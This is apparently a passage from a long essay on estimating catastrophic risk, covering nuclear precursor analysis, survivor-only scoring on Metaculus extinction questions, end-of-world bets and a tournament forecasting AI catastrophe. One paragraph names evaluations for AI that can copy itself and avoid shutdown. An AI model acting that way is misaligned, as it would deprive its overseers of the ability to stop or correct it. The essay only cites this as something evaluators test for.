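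To estimate the chance that an event would have ended in a core melt, an analyst finds the event on an event tree, gives whatever failed a probability of 1, and multiplies by the estimated probabilities of everything else on the path. Suppose a plant loses grid power for more than an hour, but its backup cooling works. In the path described earlier, only the backup's failure is left, so the chance of a melt is 1.5 in 10,000. If inspectors instead find that the backup has been broken for five weeks, the analyst multiplies that time, about a tenth of a year, by the yearly rate of grid failures (0.2) and the chance that one is long (0.2), which gives about 4 in 1,000.

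Adding up these chances and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated core-melt rate. The team's figures imply about 40 long power losses in 1,000 reactor-years. If operators record only 20, the estimate for this path falls by half. The record improves the estimate of how often long power losses happen, but the probability that the backup then fails still comes from the model. Testing that failure rate of 1.5 in 10,000 would take thousands of occasions when a plant needed the backup. An AI incident can serve as a precursor in this sense only if somebody estimates the probabilities of the steps that did not happen.

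Analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the first large set of results in 1982. They used 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a severe core damage rate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the 1975 estimate. The nuclear industry's safety institute reviewed the same events and estimated a much lower rate. The two groups agreed on what had happened but differed on how likely the events were to have led to severe core damage.

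Precursors can also be useful without a reliable estimate of total risk. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators noticed the open valve in time. An analyst could have ranked this event as serious even with large errors in the probabilities, and a warning to other plants might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later.

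Precursor analysis works less well for accidents that are missing from the event trees. The NRC followed WASH-1400 with a study of five plants, which listed kinds of failure that analysts had recognised only since 1975, including leaking seals on the pumps that circulate cooling water. The NRC advised caution about any estimated core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because the analysis might have missed some kinds of failure.

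### The cost of the worst accidents

Severity is harder to estimate than frequency because a few events account for most of the harm. In a 2017 analysis of nuclear accidents and incidents, the risk researchers Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost almost five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The rate of events costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, to about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years.

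The costs of accidents after Three Mile Island followed a Pareto distribution, the power law of the previous section, with an exponent a (1 divided by the extreme value index) between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.55, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times rarer. Rasmussen's estimated probabilities fell quickly as the number of deaths rose, because the worst accident required a very large release, bad weather and wind blowing towards a city to coincide. The comparison is loose because cost and early deaths don't always rise together. Fukushima cost far more than Three Mile Island but killed no one through acute radiation exposure.

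A Pareto distribution with a below 1 has no finite average, so its ES is infinite. Real costs must have an upper limit, but the estimated average depends on where the analyst sets it. If costs start at $20 million and a is 0.55, the median is about $70 million whether the limit is $200 billion or $2 trillion, but the higher limit raises the average from about $1.5 billion to $4.3 billion. Analysts cannot determine the right limit from the recorded accidents, because none cost close to $2 trillion.

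## Extinction questions on Metaculus: scores that only survivors receive

Human extinction, unlike a reactor accident, would leave nobody to count the damage. People have still been forecasting it for years on Metaculus, a website where members of the public give probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. One question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), closes on 2 January 2100. In October 2025 it had about 1,800 forecasters and a combined forecast of 1%.

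*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) summarises a narrower set of questions, the Ragnarök series, which Tamay developed for Metaculus in 2018. The series defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years, and near extinction as a catastrophe in which the fall reaches at least 95% within 25 years. According to the answers in September 2023, AI had a 6.16% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39% chance of causing near extinction. No other named cause had more than a 0.07% chance of causing near extinction.

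In the discussion below the summary, a user called Linch quoted a comment from one of these questions. The commenter advised forecasters to give the lowest possible probability, because they would collect the most points if humanity survived, and nobody would care about the points if it did not. The commenter called this "pseudo humorous", but Linch thought some forecasters took such remarks seriously.

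Another user, Pablo, thought the advice made little sense for a question that closes in 2100. He put the chance that Metaculus would still exist at 6%, the chance that a given user would still be alive at 1%, and the chance that such a user would still care at 15%. The product is about 1 in 10,000. Honest forecasters are just as unlikely to be rewarded. Pablo conceded that gaming could be a problem for questions with shorter horizons.

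### Answers that do not fit together

Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, complained that Metaculus's answers contradicted each other. The forecast on the extinction question was 0.3%, while the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. Combining the series' forecasts differently gave 3.66%.

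A reader replied that these were different questions, since a few hundred million people could survive a 95% fall. By then the extinction question stood at 0.5% and the series implied a 3.5% chance of a 95% fall. Those forecasts are compatible if about one such collapse in seven ends in extinction. Metaculus has a question on nearly the same conditional probability, and in October 2025 its forecast was 22%. Multiplying 3.5% by 22% gives about 0.8%, which is close to the direct forecasts. Using 12.16% instead of 3.5% gives 2.7%, nine times the 0.3% that Dickens reported.

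Gaming would also make the extinction answer too low relative to the others, but we can't tell from the forecasts whether it happened. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, the combined forecast is 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1%, so a forecaster who entered 0.1% could be gaming the question or could honestly think extinction is even less likely.

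Not all forecasters seem to game the scoring. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The 241 forecasters gave a combined answer of 45%, although a forecaster who expected to collect points only if the reduction was smaller should have answered close to zero.

### Why zero is the best answer

Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability q, reports p, and receives a penalty only if extinction does not happen. The expected penalties are

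quadratic: (1 − q) × p²

logarithmic: −(1 − q) × ln(1 − p).

Both expected penalties are zero when the reported probability p is zero, and they increase with p. The forecaster's belief q only changes the scale, so anyone who thinks survival is possible does best by reporting zero. If somebody could also apply the penalty after extinction, the quadratic rule would have a further term, q × (1 − p)², and the best report would be q.

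On Metaculus, a forecaster with a low estimate of extinction risk gains only modestly by understating it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the range of the site's baseline score, which is derived from the logarithmic rule, as −897 to +99.9 for a yes-or-no question. If we ignore the site's averaging over time, a forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 5% and reports it gets 92.6 points if humanity survives, while reporting 0.1% would get 99.9. If the site could also score forecasters after extinction, the honest report would get about 21 points more on average than the low one. Because only survivors receive scores, the low report gets about 7 points more. For someone who believes the chance is 45%, reporting 0.1% instead gains 86 points if humanity survives.

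The same distortion affects forecasts of whole distributions. Forecasters are penalized only if people survive, so their expected penalty is the probability of survival times the expected penalty under their beliefs conditional on survival. They cannot change the probability of survival, so under a strictly proper rule they get the best expected score by reporting those conditional beliefs, which give extinction zero probability.

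In *Epistemic utilities and death*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) studies a similar problem, the accuracy of a person's beliefs over a life of uncertain length. He assumes that living people know they are alive and update their beliefs accordingly. He scores the updated beliefs if the person lives and gives zero if the person dies, and proves that the resulting scoring rule is still proper. For extinction questions, this would mean removing the extinction branch from every forecast and rescaling the rest before scoring. Two forecasters who disagreed only about the probability of extinction would then get the same score, so they would have no reason either to understate it or to state it correctly.

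### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall among survivors

In the four-branch example of the first section, a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion deaths, which we can treat as extinction. Survivors see only the other three branches, whose probabilities, divided by 0.9999, are 0.9801 for no deaths, 0.0150 for 1,000 and 0.0049 for 1 million. The 99% value-at-risk (VaR) of this reduced distribution is still 1,000 deaths. Its 99% expected shortfall (ES) is

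(0.0049005 × 1,000,000 + 0.0050995 × 1,000) / 0.01 ≈ 490,600.

A forecaster who receives the quantile score, or the joint score for VaR and ES, only in years that humanity survives therefore does best by reporting a VaR of 1,000 and an ES of about 0.49 million. The VaR is correct, but the forecaster's real ES is 80.5 million.

The table shows the correct figures for other probabilities of extinction, with the three survivable branches kept in the same proportions. Survivors would see the same kind of record in every row, and the best reports under survivors-only scoring would stay at 1,000 and 490,600.

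| Yearly chance of extinction | Correct 99% VaR | Correct 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,000 | 490,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 80.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 million |
| 6 in 1,000 | 1 million | 4.8 billion |
| 2 in 100 | 8 billion | 8 billion |

The VaR is correct in the first three rows because extinction is much rarer than the worst 1% of outcomes. With a smooth loss distribution it would be slightly too low, because the survivors' 99% VaR is the full distribution's quantile at level 0.99 × (1 − e), where e is the probability of extinction. At e = 1 in 10,000, that is the 98.99% quantile. The error grows with e, and above e = 1% the true VaR is an outcome that no survivor can observe.

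Incomplete data need not have this effect if somebody knows that a loss exceeded what they could measure. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) covers forecasts of when an event will happen, scored at a fixed date by which some of the events have not happened. It proves that quantile forecasts can still be scored if the unfinished cases are recorded at the cut-off value, but that forecasts of the mean cannot. The same method works for deaths, but after extinction nobody would be left to record the cut-off value, so it would need an outside observer. If that observer recorded every loss above 10 million as exactly 10 million, the quantile score would correctly identify the VaR of 1 million in the fourth row, but in the last row it would show only that the VaR was at least 10 million. Neither the mean nor the ES could be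 recovered, because they depend on how far the losses went above the cut-off.

Survivors can thus check a VaR, approximately, only if it is below the unobservable outcomes. ES depends on those outcomes whenever their probability is above zero. In the table, extinction adds about 100 × e × 8 billion deaths to the ES until e reaches 1%.

VaR remains elicitable, and VaR and ES remain jointly elicitable, because elicitability concerns the average penalty over all possible outcomes, including those that leave no one to calculate a score. But ranking two experts requires calculating their penalties. If they disagree only about extinction, the only scores anyone will ever calculate are from years when it did not happen.

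### Bets that pay the pessimist first

One way around the problem is a bet that pays the person who expects extinction at the start. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to end the world. Under the terms given in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. For the purposes of the bet, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases.

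The bet is in effect a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. If the real interest rate is r and the bet lasts T years, the two sides break even when the probability of the end of the world is

1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a similar bet that Caplan made with Greg Colburn in 2026. Caplan paid Colburn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the start of 2030. The table gives the break-even probabilities for both bets, treating them as lasting 13 and 4 years respectively.

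| Real interest rate | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

At a 2% interest rate, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the probability of the world ending above 35%, and Caplan expects to gain if he puts it below. But Caplan wrote that he saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Someone who could otherwise borrow only at 10% would gain by taking Yudkowsky's side even if certain the world would not end. The 2026 bet is much less sensitive to interest because it is shorter.

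The price also depends on how much Caplan trusted Yudkowsky to repay him. If he saw a 20% chance of never being repaid, his expected return on the 2017 bet would fall from 5.5% a year to about 3.7%. The terms make Yudkowsky's heir liable, but only if the heir inherits more than $200 from him. Yudkowsky also had a motive unrelated to the odds. Caplan had won every public bet he had made, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use this record to keep the world from ending.

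A bet also shows only whether each person's probability is above or below the break-even point. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, the person betting on survival put the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million. Colbourn expected human-level AI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. Someone who put the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at 5% could also have bet on survival.

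A forecasting tournament could in principle get an exact probability by prepayment. Suppose that the organiser pays a forecaster who reports p an advance of 2p − p², in thousands of dollars, and the forecaster has to repay 2p if humanity survives. A report of 10% brings $190 now and a debt of $200. A forecaster who believes q expects to gain

2p − p² − (1 − q) × 2p = 2qp − p²,

which is highest at p = q. The rule is proper even though nobody settles anything after extinction.

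However, the calculation treats a dollar today and a dollar at the deadline as equally valuable. If the forecaster can earn 2% a year above inflation and the deadline is 13 years away, repaying a dollar costs only 77 cents in today's money, so a forecaster who is certain of survival does best by reporting 23%. The organiser can charge interest on the debt, but if the interest rate is 0.1 percentage points below the rate the forecaster can earn, the best report rises by about 1.3 percentage points, more than 100 times the probability of extinction in the four-branch example.

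Caplan's bets do not test severity. If an AI catastrophe killed 7 billion people and left the rest alive on Earth, he would win both.

### Questions that close early

Forecasters can expect to be alive when a question about the next few years resolves. But they still receive no score after extinction, and the shorter wait makes the points from a low answer more attractive. A shorter horizon also makes Metaculus's 0.1% floor more restrictive. On a question about a single year, a forecaster who believed the chance of extinction was 1 in 10,000 would have to report at least ten times that.

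Closing a question early can also reward pessimism if only events that have already happened are scored. Taggart and colleagues simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail and scored them after four months, using only the 21% that had failed by then. A forecaster who always predicted failure too early got a lower average penalty than the best-informed forecaster, 0.237 against 0.315. When they included the unfinished cases correctly, with a cut-off at six months, the best-informed forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.232 against 0.275. A contest on the date of an AI disaster would have the same problem if it scored only the disasters that had occurred.

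Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money, has hosted a market with another design. Its September 2024 page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* lists two markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. The ordinary market stood at 7%. The other stood at 12% and was set to resolve as "N/A" in 2027, which cancels the trades and returns the stakes.

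The gap between the two prices is in the direction that paying only survivors would produce, but neither price is a clean estimate of the probability of extinction. In the ordinary market, a trader who is sure of survival can pay 93 for a claim worth 100 in just over five years. That return of about 1.4% a year may not attract enough traders to move the price, so it could stay at 7% even if nobody thought extinction was possible. The other market pays nothing for any answer, so it is closer to an unpaid poll.

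Other schemes, including reciprocal scoring, pay forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, so forecasters can be paid without waiting to see whether extinction occurs.

### Inferring risk from a past that observers had to survive

People who estimate the risk of extinction from history face a similar gap in the data, because no one can look back on their own species' extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes estimates of some risks too low. Geologists estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions from the traces of past ones, but no one would be left to study the traces of an event that had killed everyone. The paper concludes that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

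The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In his model, each generation faces a probability P of a giant eruption, and humanity survives each eruption with probability Q. An observer knows Q and wants to estimate P from the record. Suppose Q is 0.1 and the record shows one eruption in ten generations. The table compares two possible values of P.

| | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 |
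|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving ten generations | 38.9% | 0.25% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 38.6% |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose an eruption occurs in each generation with probability P, and humanity survives each eruption with probability Q = 0.1. Given that humanity survived ten generations, a record of one eruption is almost four times more probable if P = 0.5 than if P = 0.1. This is the shadow effect, which arises because survivors of a dangerous world tend to have had an unusually quiet past. But survival itself is about 150 times more probable if P = 0.1, so surviving with one eruption on record is about 40 times more probable if P = 0.1. The probability of surviving n generations with k eruptions is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k. Since Q^k is the same for every value of P, the best estimate of P is the observed frequency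 of eruptions, as it would be for a biased coin.

The dispute is about whether an observer's own survival counts as evidence. Thomas compares the opposing view to reasoning about fish caught in a net with six-inch holes. A woman using this net learns nothing about small fish by catching only large ones, and on the opposing view a record without extinctions is equally uninformative. The cases differ because the net would normally have the same holes whatever lived in the pond, whereas the chance that humanity lasts ten generations depends heavily on P. Thomas also imagines a Martian who faces no risk of extinction and studies Earth's record from a distance. She could have found a dead planet, so no anthropic shadow affects her view, and Thomas argues that she and the human observer should reach the same estimate.

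If Thomas is right, the rule of three from the reactor section also applies to extinction, so ten years with powerful AI and no extinction would rule out, at the 5% level, a constant yearly probability of extinction above about 26%. The true probability is unlikely to be constant, because the systems change every year.

Thomas's argument also means that survivors are right to give some credit to experts who predicted survival. After a year without extinction, the difference between two experts' logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of the factor by which a Bayesian observer should multiply the odds in favour of the lower forecast. The distortion on Metaculus comes from forecasters who know this in advance and lower their forecasts to get the credit. As with the reactor record, the credit is small. Ten years of survival favour an expert who said 0.1% a year over one who said 5% by only about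 1.65 to 1.

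## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: long-run estimates and near-term accuracy

Metaculus users receive a score on an extinction question only if humanity survives, so they maximize their score by forecasting zero. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to reward long-run forecasts without waiting for the outcome. From June to October, 169 people forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with very accurate records on mostly short-range political and economic questions. The others were experts, including about 30 on AI.

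The tournament had four stages, in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better. For dates after 2030 they could not reward accuracy in the usual way, so they used reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Those who predicted the two groups most accurately got the highest reciprocal scores.

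### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring is a type of peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic procedure.

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent teams.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
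3. Once both teams have answered, the organiser pays each forecaster a prize that shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and the other team's median grows.

The organiser pays the prize within days, so a forecaster gains nothing by betting on survival. But forecasters could agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

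The lazy equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and if everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Then the only way to match the others is to do the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

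Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Each forecaster does some research and gets an estimate that is right on average, with less random error the more effort they put in. The forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, which the organiser can raise by offering a larger prize. The best report is then

(α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others' reports) / (α + π).

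If everyone's estimate is right on average, the forecaster's own estimate is also the best guess of the others' estimates. Both terms then favor an honest answer. A larger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

The result assumes that errors are random. If all the forecasters share the same error, they can predict each other perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance and expects the others to say 2%. If the prize π is three times α, the best report is (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4, or 4%. Doubling the prize lowers it to about 3.1%. Raising the prize therefore gets the organiser more effort, but also a report closer to the expected consensus.

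To avoid a biased consensus, Karger and colleagues propose recruiting only people with good records. Another problem is that forecasters may ignore information the other team is unlikely to have. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5%. At 1% each, though, the chance is about 60%, and if only one opponent finds the article, that person changes the team's median only by persuading others. Forecasters may also be lazy or collude with a friend on the other team. Requiring visible contributions to team discussions helps with laziness, and keeping team membership anonymous makes collusion harder.

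Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's. A dissenter could therefore give a personal forecast of 10% and predict that others would say 2% without lowering their reciprocal score. However, the reciprocal score did not directly reward careful personal forecasts. The medians below come from these personal forecasts.

### The evidence for it

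In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes by predicting the outcomes accurately, and another by matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group knew that a random draw would decide the prizes. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better.

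| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the middle forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes, and both did better than the control group. On all five percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant.

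The percentile measure is flawed for tail risk because it adds up the squared gaps between the outcome and each of the five stated percentiles (5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th). Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by stating the mean five times. For a normally distributed temperature with a mean of 75 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, reporting the five percentiles honestly gives an expected penalty of about 1,130, while reporting 75 five times gives 500. The experiment therefore does not show whether reciprocal scoring produces good estimates of extreme outcomes.

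The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for accuracy against the real outcomes, which arrived less than four weeks later, so anyone trying to match them had good reason to work out what would happen. On a question about 2100, neither the forecaster nor the people whose answers the forecaster has to predict will be scored against the outcome any time soon.

A second study used questions with no observable answer. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many US COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting ranking of policies looks sound in hindsight. But the method rewards teams for matching each other's estimates, so their convergence is weak evidence of accuracy.

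Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this kind of measure a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard. They recommend pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one so that forecasters get quick feedback. They advise trusting the reciprocal scores only if they reduce noise or bias in the estimates or help predict observable outcomes.

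### The estimates for 2100 and the expected shortfall they imply

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. Hadshar reports these medians.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
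| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

To see what the figures for 2100 imply about expected shortfall (ES), treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs and assume a population of 8 billion. For the superforecasters, the worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of a 0.38% chance of extinction, a 1.75% chance of a lesser catastrophe, which kills at least 800 million, and a 0.37% chance of something smaller, possibly no deaths at all. The 97.5% ES is therefore at least

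(0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 0.8 billion) / 0.025 ≈ 1.8 billion deaths.

The AI experts put the probability of extinction at 3%, so every outcome in the worst 2.5% is extinction and their ES is 8 billion deaths. Their 97.5% value-at-risk (VaR) is also 8 billion. The superforecasters' VaR is below 800 million because they put the probability of catastrophe below 2.5%.

The superforecasters' 1.8 billion is a minimum because the tournament did not ask how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. If such a catastrophe left only slightly more than 5,000 survivors, the ES would be about 6.9 billion. The experts' ES has no such range because it is already at the maximum of 8 billion, and it would stay there if their chance of extinction rose from 3% to 30%. At the 95% level, which leaves more room for the two groups' figures to differ, the minimum ES is about 0.9 billion for the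 superforecasters and 5.1 billion for the experts.

These calculations may not reflect any one participant's beliefs, because the person with the median forecast of catastrophe may not be the one with the median forecast of extinction. Superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards add up to about 0.47%, but their median forecast of extinction from any cause was 1%. The gap could reflect causes that nobody listed, or arise because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians.

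A median also ignores how far the other forecasts are from it, much as VaR ignores the size of the losses beyond it. If six forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.38% and five put it at 20%, the median is 0.38%. It would be the same if the five had said 1%. The average with the 20% forecasts is 9.3%, which would make the 97.5% ES 8 billion deaths.

### Lower estimates from the best predictors of other people

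Participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates, among both superforecasters and experts. The next table shows the ES calculation for the top fifth of each group at predicting other people's forecasts.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Minimum 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.8 billion |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% | 0.8 billion |
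| All AI experts | 12% | 3% | 8 billion |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% | 1.5 billion |

Relying only on the best reciprocal scorers would cut the minimum ES for AI experts by a factor of more than five, based on five people. That would be reasonable if people who predict others' forecasts well also forecast the distant future well. Hadshar notes some evidence that they are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones.

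Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Familiarity could also explain this, even if superforecasters were no more accurate, since they form a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring favors members of the larger or better-connected camp, even if the other camp is right.

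### The questions that resolved by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked against real outcomes by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

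Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last row covers gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
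|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, someone who started with equal trust in the two groups' views on AI should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the products of the two columns. But fast progress in AI probably explains all four, and each result alone favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

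Experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for direct removal of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with 0.32 million for superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast change, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

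Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. A no-change rule would give human extinction a probability of zero in every period and would score perfectly unless extinction happened, in which case no one could score it.

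The institute had hoped to learn from the short-run results whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters were therefore not detectably more or less worried about extinction. With around 170 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the data do not exclude a weak link. Accuracy on 38 questions also depends partly on luck, which would make any real link look weaker than it is.

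### Timelines and the risk estimates

Faster AI progress could still change the long-run estimates if forecasters' estimates of risk are low because they expect advanced AI to arrive late. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. The median among superforecasters who answered was 1%, compared with 0.225% without that condition. Among AI experts who answered, it was 6%, compared with 2%.

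If AI benchmark results convinced superforecasters that such AI would certainly arrive by 2070, their median should thus rise about fourfold. Extinction alone would then contribute 3.2 billion deaths to their 97.5% ES, instead of 0.7 billion. The experts would still put the risk six times higher, down from nine times. Most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and benchmark results do little to settle that.

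The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. For human extinction by 2030, superforecasters gave 0.0001% and experts 0.02%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

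### Extreme estimates for distant dates

Participants spent four months discussing these questions, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if both sides weighed the evidence like ideal Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them with the outcome. In support, they found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how much AI risk others would forecast.

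Both findings allow other readings. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. Between 2030 and 2100, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI grows by a factor of 3,800, compared with 150 for the AI experts. The AI benchmark results also suggest that the experts' short-range forecasts were, if anything, not extreme enough.

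Forecasters who overestimate how worried other people are may do so because they mostly know people who share their views. Their mistake is about other people and is little evidence about AI itself, but it lowers their reciprocal scores, which depend on predicting what others will say. This mistake alone could therefore produce some of the link between high reciprocal scores and low risk estimates.

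### The search for early indicators

If the long-run outcome cannot be checked in time, forecasters could look for events in the next few years that should change their minds about it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for such events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

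The participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, for instance the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants estimated that resolving one of the top questions would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

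An invented example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a worried forecaster gives such a finding a 50% chance, and would raise their risk estimate from 20% to 22.5% if it happened and lower it to 17.5% if it didn't. A sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move from 0.12% to 0.66% or to 0.06%. Neither expects their estimate to change on average, which is true of any consistent forecaster. The gap between them is now 19.9 points. It would widen to 21.8 with a finding and narrow to 17.4 without one. If the chance of a finding is 30%, midway between their two probabilities for it, the expected gap is about 18.8 points, 1.1 less than today.

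This narrowing of the expected gap comes entirely from the two forecasters' disagreement about how likely the finding is. The size of the change also depends on how the gap is measured. A finding would make the sceptic's estimate more than five times higher, which barely changes the gap in percentage points but reduces the ratio between the two forecasts from 167 to 34.

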